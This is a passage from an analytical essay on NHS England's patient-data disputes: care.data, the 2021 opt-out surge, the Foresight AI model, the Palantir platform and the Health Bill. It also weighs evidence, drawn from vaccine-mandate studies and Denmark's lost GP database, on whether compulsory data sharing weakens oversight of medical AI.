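These figures contradict a claim by James Frith, the health innovation minister. In a letter to MPs of 21 August 2026, Frith wrote that the 2021 plan had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1 percent to above 5 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). He is right about the final rate but not the starting one. The count at the end of May 2021 was 1,683,420. If the rate had been below 1 percent when the plan began, more than a million people would have had to opt out in its first 19 days,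 a faster pace than in June, just before the deadline. A simpler explanation is that many of those who refused care.data were still in the count. Frith's version makes the 2021 revolt look almost twice as large as it was and leaves out the effect of the earlier one.

By the end of June, 5.53 percent of women and 4.41 percent of men had opted out. The rate was highest among people in their thirties, at 6.37 percent, while only 1.38 percent of children under ten had opted out. In Oldham the rate was 11.35 percent, almost five times the rate in Doncaster. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link between an area's opt-out rate and how poor it was.

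Researchers can adjust for age, sex and place because the NHS publishes those figures, but they cannot adjust for illness. Uneven refusals can therefore make a disease look rarer than it is, or make two conditions look linked when they are not. As Tazare and colleagues point out, a study could find such a false link if people with anxiety and people with a rare cancer both opt out more often than others.

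### Foresight and the Covid-19 records

In 2020 the NHS began collecting patients' coded GP histories for work on Covid-19. Researchers later linked these with other records, such as hospital admissions and vaccinations, and used the de-identified records of about 57 million people to train Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Teams at University College London and King's College London were testing whether its predictions could help the NHS treat people earlier, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

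The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected that they had not known an AI model was being trained on data that practices had supplied for Covid-19 research. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA doubted that this use matched what patients expected. Kamila Hawthorne, then the college's chair, pointed out in an RCGP statement (2025) that GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records. The two bodies asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to report itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator.

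NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it. It maintained that only approved researchers had worked on the data, inside its secure environment, and that staff checked all results before release. It also said that an advisory group of GPs had reviewed the agreement that gave the researchers the data.

medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) disputes that last point. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, searched the minutes and found that the GPs' group had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. Work on Foresight began in 2023, and the minutes do not mention it. Both accounts can be true, because the doctors seem to have reviewed a broad project on heart disease and Covid-19 that later came to include an AI model. A permit under the European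 Health Data Space would make this harder, since it names the purpose and a new purpose needs a new application.

Opting out gave patients less protection than they might have assumed. NHS England did not apply the national data opt-out to the pandemic collection, which medConfidential accepts was legitimate for pandemic work. Only a type 1 opt-out kept a patient's GP history out of the collection. The records of someone who used the national opt-out in June 2021 may therefore have been in Foresight's training data four years later.

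The dispute also slowed other research. According to medConfidential, NHS England ended the approval route that Foresight had used and sent the pending projects to its usual advisers, who declined to support most of them. Some of those studies may have been worthwhile, but the outcome suggests the earlier route had been too lenient. NHS England had refused requests to take the Foresight model out of the secure environment and does not appear to have announced that work on it has resumed.

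### Palantir and the wrong opt-out

The Federated Data Platform links patient and hospital data across NHS trusts, the bodies that run England's hospitals. In 2023 NHS England gave Palantir the lead role in a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. Campaigners object to the company's work for the Israeli military and for US immigration enforcement. Others fear the NHS will come to depend on one supplier. Palantir replies that it handles patient data only on the NHS's instructions, and one of its executives has denied that the Israeli military used its technology for targeting.

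The NHS made matters worse by misdescribing the arrangement. In June 2026 Preet Kaur Gill, then the health innovation minister, apologised to MPs because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on confidentiality, wrong information about access to the platform. *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (Digital Health News, 2026) reports Gill's assurance that the mistake was in the paperwork and did not affect the safeguards. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) explains that the paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir's staff could see identifiable records in part of the platform. A supplier's engineers may well need such access to keep a system running, but the error gave people who already distrusted Palantir a reason to distrust the NHS's description of its access.

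According to Frith's letter, about 20,000 extra people opted out when the NHS announced the platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more did so in the four months before he wrote. He blamed media interest and mistrust of Palantir, and warned that the government might not achieve its health plan if patients stopped sharing their data. The 60,000 are about 0.1 percent of the population. The monthly rate of opt-outs in June 2021 was roughly 90 times as high.

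Even that small figure probably overstates Palantir's effect. The national opt-out rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points between November 2024 and May 2026, or roughly 130,000 people in 18 months. That is about 7,000 a month, compared with 15,000 a month in Frith's four months, so perhaps half of the 60,000 would have opted out anyway. A bill on patient records, a doctors' campaign and reports of data breaches at UK Biobank in the same four months may have prompted some of the others, but the NHS does not record why people opt out.

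The larger problem is that the opt-out does not cover the platform, as a minister confirmed in a written answer in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). The government still counts the platform as direct care.

Patients could easily have misunderstood whether they could opt out of NHS England's data platform. In November 2023 NHS England said on its website that they could not, then changed the answer to say that it would always respect the national opt-out, according to a peer's question in Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2023). Both answers were defensible, but a worried patient would probably take the second to mean that they could opt out of the platform. In 2026 the National Data Guardian (2026) removed a passage about the opt-out from a statement on the platform because it might have confused readers.

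Opting out removes people from research. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of GP records used by medical researchers, receives no new data about a patient who registers either a type 1 or a national opt-out, as a minister explains in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*. If Marta lived in England and opted out in protest at Palantir, researchers studying heart failure would stop receiving updates to her GP history. The number of people who have opted out for this reason is unknown, but the tracker survey described earlier suggests it is more than a handful.

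Other people objected to the platform itself. By the end of September, more than 44,000 had used their right to object under data protection law, which an organisation can override only on compelling grounds. Stanciuc (2026), in *44,000 object to Palantir’s NHS data platform, the Guardian reports*, adds that the health charity Medact counted more than 85,000 formal complaints to hospitals. Because the group 38 Degrees co-ordinated the legal objections, they probably took less effort than individual letters would have. They still suggest that many objectors would not have opted out of research if the NHS had given them a simple way to refuse the platform.

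In June the Commons science committee also urged the government to use a break clause that would have ended the contract in 2027. In July the health committee asked ministers to find an alternative, citing mistrust among the public and doctors and a lack of evidence for the platform's benefits (Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*). On 16 November Frith announced a compromise under which the contract will run until March 2029 and the search for a successor will begin in the second half of 2027. Good Law Project celebrated the decision on behalf of campaigners (*WIN*, 2026), while Palantir called it good news for patients and the NHS (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). Frith did not rule out a new bid by the company.

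### The Health Bill and the single patient record

While that dispute was growing, the government proposed a new duty to share data. The Health Bill, which it brought to Parliament in May 2026, would create a single patient record that combines information from GPs, hospitals and social care. Doctors anywhere in England could then see the same history, and patients could read it in the NHS app. The government plans to give all patients a basic version from 2028 and a full one by 2030.

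The bill lets the health secretary set by regulation who must share data, who may see them and how the state will enforce the duty, but it does not list what a practice must hand over. The government expects the duty to apply to general practices. The data would include diagnoses, prescriptions, scans and readings such as blood pressure. Practices that refuse could face financial penalties. According to Understanding Patient Data, the regulations could also lift the duty of confidentiality to the extent needed for the record to support patients' care.

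The record is for treatment, so this is a duty to share for primary use. The dispute is over what else the record could be used for. The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), says that the bill creates no new legal route to the record for research or planning, and that anyone who wants it for those purposes must rely on existing law. Pulse's *GP leaders warn Health Bill gives ministers sweeping powers over patient data* quotes a clause that would let the health secretary disclose personal information to help research, or whenever the secretary considers it a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Pulse takes this clause to cover the record. If it does, the government's assurance is true only in a narrow sense, because the same bill sets out powers that would make the record available. Parliament could settle the question by stating which clause prevails.

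The bill would also transfer NHS England's power to require data from health bodies to the health secretary. In a second fact sheet, also called *Health Bill*, the government mentions the future use of AI as one reason for giving its data functions a clearer and more flexible legal basis, and promises to keep the strict rules on access. A company would still need separate legal permission to train a model on the data, but the records would already be connected.

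GP leaders accept the aim more readily than the method. The BMA complained that nobody had consulted its GP committee on the design of the single record, who would see it or which company would run it. It wants patients to be able to check in the app who has looked at their records. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, asked who would be liable for mistakes that other providers add to a patient's record. NHS England's Phil Koczan answered that the system will connect existing records instead of copying them all into one database, and that staff will see only what they need. The public seems more favourable. Most of the 2,000 people who took part in government discussions wanted a single record, although they also asked for strong security and openness.

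On 10 May, after reports that the bill would compel GPs to share patient data, the BMA (2026) reminded patients that they could opt out of secondary uses. That opt-out does not match the complaint, because it would limit what researchers could later take from the record but would not keep anyone out of a record used for treatment. The bill had passed the Commons by the autumn and was still before Parliament on 1 December.

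### The doctors' contract dispute

In May 2026 the BMA also asked GPs in England to stop sharing patient data for secondary uses. *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (Tonkin, 2026) describes a dispute over pay and conditions rather than a protest on behalf of patients. The government had imposed a new contract on general practices after almost 17,000 GPs voted against it. Its requirements included unlimited same-day access for urgent patients. The union hoped that withholding data would show ministers how much the health service depends on what practices hold.

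Privacy played some part in the GPs' action. Katie Bramall, who chairs the BMA's GP committee, spoke of organisations whose values might not match those of the NHS. The union named Palantir in its notes to journalists and predicted that patient groups would welcome the action. But the campaign began on 1 May, before the government introduced the bill, and the union was ready to negotiate about the contract. The number of practices that withheld data would therefore be weak evidence of what GPs think of AI.

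The GPs' action covered only voluntary agreements, since practices cannot lawfully withhold data they have a duty to supply. Understanding Patient Data's *Single Patient Record Second Reading Briefing* (2026) describes the bill as a move from local discretion to national coordination. The bill would also take away some of the GPs' bargaining power. Ministers who want reliable data therefore have a reason to compel practices to share it, and practices have a reason to resist that is unrelated to confidentiality.

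### Separating the causes

England's disputes differ enough to show which causes mattered, though not how much each one did.

| | Who had no choice | What came as a surprise | Controversial company | Main form of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **care.data** | Practices | The scheme itself, for many patients | No | Over a million opt-outs |
| **2021 plan** | Practices | A six-week deadline | No | 1.34 million opt-outs in a month |
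| **Foresight** | Practices, for Covid-19 work | Use of the data for AI | No | Doctors' organisations |
| **Palantir platform** | Patients, who have no national opt-out from it | Staff access to identifiable records | Yes | Legal objections, complaints and about 60,000 opt-outs |

Compulsion alone did not produce a revolt. In May 2025 NHS England told practices that it would soon instruct them to make data available to OpenSAFELY for research beyond Covid-19. Researchers using OpenSAFELY send their programs to the records and get back only checked results. The instruction set off no protest comparable to the one over Foresight a few weeks later, although both projects used GP data from much the same population. The two differed in that doctors knew about the OpenSAFELY change in advance and the system kept the records out of researchers' sight.

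Mass opt-outs do not require an unpopular company, since the largest wave came in 2021 without one. But the Palantir case shows that a company can keep a dispute going for years. People can accept a procedure, or officials can fix it, but the objection to a supplier's other customers remains for as long as the contract lasts. The low number of opt-outs in 2026 is a poor measure of public anger, because there was no deadline and the opt-out did not apply.

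The one element all four disputes share is surprise, since patients or doctors learned from critics or the press something that officials could have told them first. This suggests that surprise contributes to disputes but doesn't prove it, because data projects in England that cause no dispute rarely make the news, and some of them may have been explained just as poorly. A better test would compare schemes that officials announced in different ways before anyone knew which would cause trouble.

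### Opt-out rates in other countries

Australia, Austria and Germany have each created electronic patient records by default and let people refuse. The rates below for these countries are approximate.

| Scheme | What a person refuses | Share who opted out |
|---|---|---|
| **England, national data opt-out** | Research and planning | 5.6% in May 2026 |
| **Australia, My Health Record** | Having the record | About 10% by early 2019 |
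| **Austria, ELGA** | Having the record, or parts of it | About 3% |
| **Germany, electronic patient record** | Having the record | About 5% at its launch in 2025 |

The comparison is rough, because opting out doesn't affect an English patient's own care, while Australians who refused the record gave up a possible benefit at their next hospital visit. Australia has the highest opt-out rate even though its patients had more to lose, which suggests that how a program is introduced matters more than what people stand to lose.

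Australia's rollout was also close to an experiment, because the government tried the opt-out in two regions before extending it to the whole country. In the 2016 trial, about 2 percent of people refused. The national rollout in 2018 caused a public row because the law seemed to let police see records without a court order. Parliament tightened the law that November, while people could still opt out, and the government extended the deadline to the end of January. The share of people who refused nationally was about five times the share in the trial. The longer deadline may account for some of the difference, and the trial regions may have been unusual, but the row over police access is the most likely explanation.

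A scheme can keep most of its participants despite criticism, as Austria and Germany show. Austria's doctors' chamber campaigned against the health record for years, and security researchers in Germany demonstrated ways to break into the new system weeks before it started. Yet opt-out rates in both countries stayed at or below England's. Patients there could see that the record was for their own treatment, and they faced no single deadline for opting out. Under England's 2021 plan, the benefits lay in research that patients might never notice, and people believed they had to act by 23 June.

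A lack of opt-outs or protests does not always mean that people accept a scheme. Germany's insurance research database has no general opt-out, so it has no opt-out rate, and in Taiwan hardly anyone protested during the two decades when patients could not refuse. Some people may have stayed in Germany's electronic patient record because they have never opened it. To find out whether people accept its scheme, a government would have to ask those who have heard of it and know how to opt out.

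## Whether refusal weakens later oversight of AI

England's disputes took more than a million patients' records out of research and stopped work on one AI model. Critics of mandates predict a further cost, which is that the anger will weaken the public bodies that are supposed to keep AI safe. The argument has four premises:

1. A mandate makes people distrust the data scheme.
2. The distrust spreads from the scheme to the bodies that oversee AI.
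3. Those bodies then lose data, cooperation or authority.
4. They lose more than the mandate gave them.

So a mandate leaves AI less well supervised than it would otherwise have been.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If Marta resents the company that trained a model on her bills but still trusts the agency that licenses medical software, the argument fails at the second premise. Even if each premise had a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be only 24 percent (0.7⁴).

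The closest evidence comes from research on compulsory vaccination and from a Danish database of patient records that closed after a revolt. None of this evidence measures the effect on AI oversight.

### Compulsion and distrust

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, came closest to testing a data mandate. In spring 2020 she asked 4,799 Germans about five measures against Covid-19, including a phone app that would use people's movements and contacts to warn them of a possible infection. They said how far they would agree to use the app if the government only recommended it, and if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. The share who fully agreed fell from about 36 percent for the voluntary app to 18 percent for the compulsory one, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 22 to 41 percent.

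The answers seem realistic, since about 37 percent of people with a suitable phone downloaded Germany's voluntary app within six weeks of its launch that June. Compulsion made no difference on average to support for masks or travel limits, but Schmelz suggests that it may provoke more resistance where it intrudes on privacy, which would make health records one of the harder cases.

But Schmelz measured agreement with a policy, not trust in the government. People who already distrusted the government disliked compulsion more, so distrust may cause resentment of mandates as well as result from it. Her follow-up paper with the economist Samuel Bowles, *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, found that opposition to enforced vaccination grew while average public trust stayed high. People can evidently object to compulsion without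 losing trust in the authorities that want it.

The timing of a mandate also matters. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, surveyed 2,018 Germans three times between spring 2020 and May 2021. Only 3.3 percent opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, while 16.5 percent consistently opposed compulsory vaccination. Three-quarters of this second group had been willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. An early mandate might therefore have hardened temporary doubts. By May 2021 a mandate would have had little net effect, because it would have won over almost as many undecided people as it put off.

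If data mandates work the same way, a government provokes the most resistance when it compels people who have not yet had time to form an opinion. England's 2021 plan, with its six-week deadline, fits this pattern. The European Health Data Space leaves four years between the law and the first duty to supply records, but the delay helps only if patients hear about it in the meantime.

### Whether distrust spreads

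The best experimental evidence that resentment of compulsion spreads to voluntary decisions comes from *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination* (Betsch and Böhm, 2016). In an online game, 297 people made two vaccination decisions, with rewards that depended on their choices. The first vaccination was compulsory for 144 randomly assigned participants and voluntary for the other 153. The second was voluntary for everyone. Among participants who already had a rather negative view of vaccination, compulsion caused anger, and uptake of the second vaccine was 39 percent lower.

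Because the game assigned compulsion at random, it gives good evidence that compulsion caused the drop. But the game was small, the vaccines were imaginary, and participants made the second decision right after the first, when they were probably still angry. A patient who resents a data mandate may have years to forget it before a regulator needs anything from her.

Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, found that a mandate for one vaccine could make some people less willing to have another and others more willing. In the study, 993 Germans imagined that Covid vaccination was either voluntary or compulsory, then rated their anger and their intention to have a flu vaccine on seven-point scales. Compulsion raised average anger from 2.54 to 3.44. Among people who opposed mandates, this anger lowered the intention to have a flu vaccine by an estimated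 0.85 points. Among people who favoured mandates, the voluntary policy was more annoying, and compulsion raised the intention by 0.29 points. Explaining why high vaccination rates matter reduced the drop among opponents only slightly, to 0.70 points.

These estimates are less reliable than the ones from the game, because the researchers randomly assigned the policy but not the anger, and people who anger easily may also be more likely to avoid flu vaccines. Still, the result suggests that the effect of a mandate depends on how many people already wanted one. Where most people favour it, the average effect on cooperation could be positive.

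The evidence from real mandates is more mixed. Rains and Richards (2024) reported that US states with Covid vaccine mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned such mandates. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran their analysis without adjusting for each state's Covid vaccination rate and found that mandate states had higher uptake of both. The adjustment compares a state that needed a mandate to reach, say, 70 percent with one that got there without a mandate, where people were probably keener on vaccines to begin with. The mandate state would look worse even if its mandate had done no harm. Neither analysis shows what mandates cause, because the two groups of states differ in many other ways.

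France is the clearest case against the prediction. In 2018 it raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from three to 11, although several experts warned this would harden resistance. Lévy-Bruhl, Fonteneau and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the impact of the extension of vaccination mandates*, looked at children born too early for the new law to apply to them. The share of these children who had received a first measles vaccine by 14 months rose from 74.7 to 77.7 percent, after barely moving the year before. Uptake of the human papillomavirus vaccine, which stayed voluntary, also rose sharply. A measles outbreak and a government publicity campaign probably explain part of the increase, so the mandate may not have helped, but it did not cause the collapse that critics feared.

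Many French people also accepted a law they partly disliked. *Mandatory vaccination*, an editorial, describes a survey of 3,222 people in which more than two-thirds agreed with the wider mandate and about 57 percent called it authoritarian, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views.

Distrust does spread when something goes badly wrong. *EXPERTISE, DISAGREEMENT, and TRUST IN VACCINE SCIENCE AND POLICY* describes a dengue vaccine that some countries introduced although one group of experts had warned of its risks. The harm they predicted occurred, and trust in vaccines in general fell steeply in the affected communities. People lost trust because officials had not heeded a warning and injuries followed, not because of compulsion. The equivalent for health records would be a serious leak from a database that critics had called unsafe.

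### From vaccines to data

Two vaccines are much more alike than a data scheme and an AI regulator, because the same doctors offer both vaccines and people have the same fears about them. Most patients never deal with the agency that checks medical software, and distrust of a company may make them want a stricter regulator. In England, opponents of Palantir's contract welcomed oversight by parliamentary committees.

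People also notice a vaccine mandate because they have to do something. A data mandate applies to the hospital or insurer, so many patients never hear of it and don't get angry about it. Those who find out later may be angrier because nobody told them.

The critics' argument is stronger for data in one respect, however. Under the European Health Data Space, the same authority will provide records to public bodies for regulation and to companies for training, and the same opt-out will cover both. Unless her country offers separate choices, Marta cannot refuse the company without also withdrawing her records from the data that a regulator could use to check the company's product. Because of this design, her refusal can weaken oversight even if she trusts the regulator completely. A country can limit this by letting people refuse commercial uses alone, or by passing a law that opens opted-out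 records to public bodies for public health purposes.

### Why checking a medical AI takes patient records

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. The law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, explains that most medical devices with AI count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. Industry associations wanted to avoid this second set of rules, but lawmakers kept it and postponed the duties for such devices to 2 August 2028.

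Suppose Marta's clinic uses the company's heart failure model once it is on sale. The software can record that it rated her as low risk, but not what happened to her afterwards. If she is later admitted for heart failure in another city, the clinic and the company may never learn that the prediction was wrong. When the model warns of heart failure and the patient doesn't develop it, the warning is just as hard to judge, because it may have been a false alarm or the treatment may have worked. Checking the model's accuracy requires linking its predictions to later diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions.

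Detecting bias takes even more data. Suppose 1,000 patients go into hospital with heart failure and the model had flagged 650 of them, the 65 percent the company promised. Of the 1,000, 900 belong to a country's majority and 100 to an ethnic minority. The model flagged 67 percent of the majority (603 patients) but only 47 percent of the minority (47 patients). Only a comparison of the groups reveals this gap, because the overall rate is as promised.

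| Minority patients in the data | Share flagged | Margin of error (percentage points) | Can an auditor tell it from 67%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 100** | 47% | ±10 | Yes |
| **20, after 80 opt out** | About 47% | ±22 | No |

In the second row, only 8 percent of all patients have opted out, assuming nobody in the majority did. A regulator could see this modest opt-out rate and still be unable to show that the model fails the group that trusts the health service least.

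There is some evidence that falling trust reduces cooperation in this way. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions*, a review, describes a study of 80,906 French adults during the pandemic. Among those undecided about vaccination, the odds of being vaccinated were 18 percent lower for people who lost trust in the government than for those who had distrusted it all along. Losing trust may do more harm than never having had it, though the study could not rule out that other differences between the two groups explained the result.

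Without national records, regulators would still have some ways to oversee AI. Hospitals can check a model against their own patients, and researchers can ask a sample of patients for consent. But hospital data omit patients treated elsewhere, and volunteers may be the people for whom the model works best. If regulators have no independent data, they must rely more on what the company reports about its own product. The AI Act's recent amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even with that permission, regulators would still lack the records of people who have withdrawn them.

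### Denmark's general practice database

Denmark has already lost a database that could have been used for such checks. A small group of Danish GPs built it around 2005 to help colleagues treat chronic illness. *Dangers of the digital fit* (Wadmann and Hoeyer, 2018) traces its history through documents and 15 interviews. Software copied coded data from each practice to the database every day, so a GP could see, for example, which diabetic patients had missed their yearly check-up. Even a doctor who later led the opposition remembered this overview as fantastic.

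The copying took GPs no effort, so few noticed how much it had grown. The database began in 2007 with only diabetes diagnoses and within a couple of years received all coded diagnoses, according to *Denmark plans to preserve illegally collected medical data* (2015) by the digital rights group EDRi. In 2010 a collective agreement required practices to install the software. Researchers used the data in about 80 projects, regional officials wanted to monitor the quality of care, and the government hoped health data would stimulate the economy.

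In 2013 the regions and the GPs failed to agree on a new contract, partly because the regions wanted data on individual doctors' performance. The national government responded with a law requiring GPs to report certain data or pay fines. The day before it took effect, two GPs and about 70 colleagues uninstalled the software and publicised it on Facebook. Journalists took up the story in 2014, and about 20,000 people asked to opt out. That autumn the authorities concluded that the collection was probably illegal and suspended it. The law let GPs pass on data without consent only for limited groups of patients, and the database had long included others.

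A second dispute followed over the records already collected. The National Archives wanted to keep them for historians, and the culture minister proposed sealing them for up to 230 years. In May 2015 the minister gave way. Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af arkivloven* (2015), a parliamentary committee's report, put patients' trust in the health service above the records' historical value. The region that held the database could then delete everything it had collected without permission. For four smaller databases that had once had official approval, on diabetes, heart failure, depression and chronic lung disease, the health ministry (Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet) let the region decide what to do.

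The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the collapse left Denmark one of its few members unable to monitor the performance of primary care. Patients also lost online access to their care records. *OECD urges Denmark to get its primary care database back online* (Science|Business, 2017) quotes the OECD calling the loss a "major reversal of transparency and public accountability". GPs and regions did not agree to restart collection until 2017, and then only for selected data and purposes.

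The Danish case is strong evidence that refusal can destroy a means of oversight, though of doctors rather than AI. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the critics' argument. The authorities lost the data because GPs resisted and the collection had no proper legal basis, so a lawful scheme might have survived the same protest. Surveys continued to find relatively high trust in Danish state institutions, which suggests that the loss did not come from Danes turning against the state.

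The overseers may also have lost less than the OECD suggests, because the unit that ran the database had refused to give the authorities data on individual doctors. Many of the GPs who protested feared for their patients' privacy, but they also objected to officials using the records to judge their work. A hospital or company whose AI performs badly would have a similar reason to welcome protests against data sharing.

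### When the loss exceeds the gain

The Danish database had worked before GPs had to join, so the revolt destroyed more than the requirement had added. A mandate adds least where people already cooperate. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* estimates that American state mandates raised the share of vaccinated health workers by 2.9 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 84 to 88 percent.

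An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a regulator that checks medical AI can get records on 40 percent of patients by asking hospitals. A mandate with England's opt-out rate would raise this to about 94 percent. If a revolt brought the mandate down and offended hospitals stopped cooperating, the regulator would be left with 20 percent. Let p be the chance of such a collapse. The mandate leaves the regulator worse off on average if

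94(1 − p) + 20p < 40,

which is true when p is above about 73 percent. If hospitals had willingly supplied records on 85 percent of patients, a 12 percent chance of collapse would be enough.

The critics' last premise is therefore hard to defend in a country where hospitals routinely refuse requests, but quite plausible in one like Denmark. However, the calculation assumes that the regulator uses the records. If only companies and researchers apply for them, the regulator gains nothing from the mandate, and any loss of cooperation weakens oversight.

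### Protests that built oversight

Protest can also lead to new oversight. In November 2014, nine months after NHS England suspended care.data, the health secretary appointed the doctor Fiona Caldicott as the first National Data Guardian. Her 2016 review proposed a simpler way for patients to opt out, and the government closed care.data when it published the review. The national data opt-out followed in 2018, and a law passed that year gave the guardian a statutory role. Caldicott had already chaired an independent panel on the use of health information, so some of this might have happened anyway, but the protest over care.data strengthened the case for it.

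The National Data Guardian can advise but cannot fine anyone or ban a project. It can still have influence. When NHS England gave the guardian wrong information about access to Palantir's platform, a minister had to apologise to Parliament.

In Taiwan, the refusal of only seven people led to a court ruling and then to a law with rules on who may receive insurance records and a council drawn mostly from outside government. Denmark's dispute also led to reforms. According to Science|Business, parliament agreed in 2017 on the principles that a new database should limit the use of identifiable data and that Danes should know what their records are used for.

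England's dispute over Foresight is the case closest to AI oversight. The doctors' complaints led to more scrutiny of the AI model, but only after its developers had trained it. The complaints also delayed other research.

Most of these reforms control who may use the data. None of them makes anyone responsible for checking whether a model misses heart failure in a minority group. The opt-out, the protesters' main gain, removes some of the records that such a check would need. Protest can therefore weaken oversight of AI even as it strengthens oversight of data.

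England also had less to lose than Denmark, where GPs had used their database for years. Care.data ended before it had built a database, so its opponents took nothing away from the people who monitor the health service. If European regulators come to depend on mandated records after 2029, a revolt then would do much more damage than objections that governments hear and answer now.
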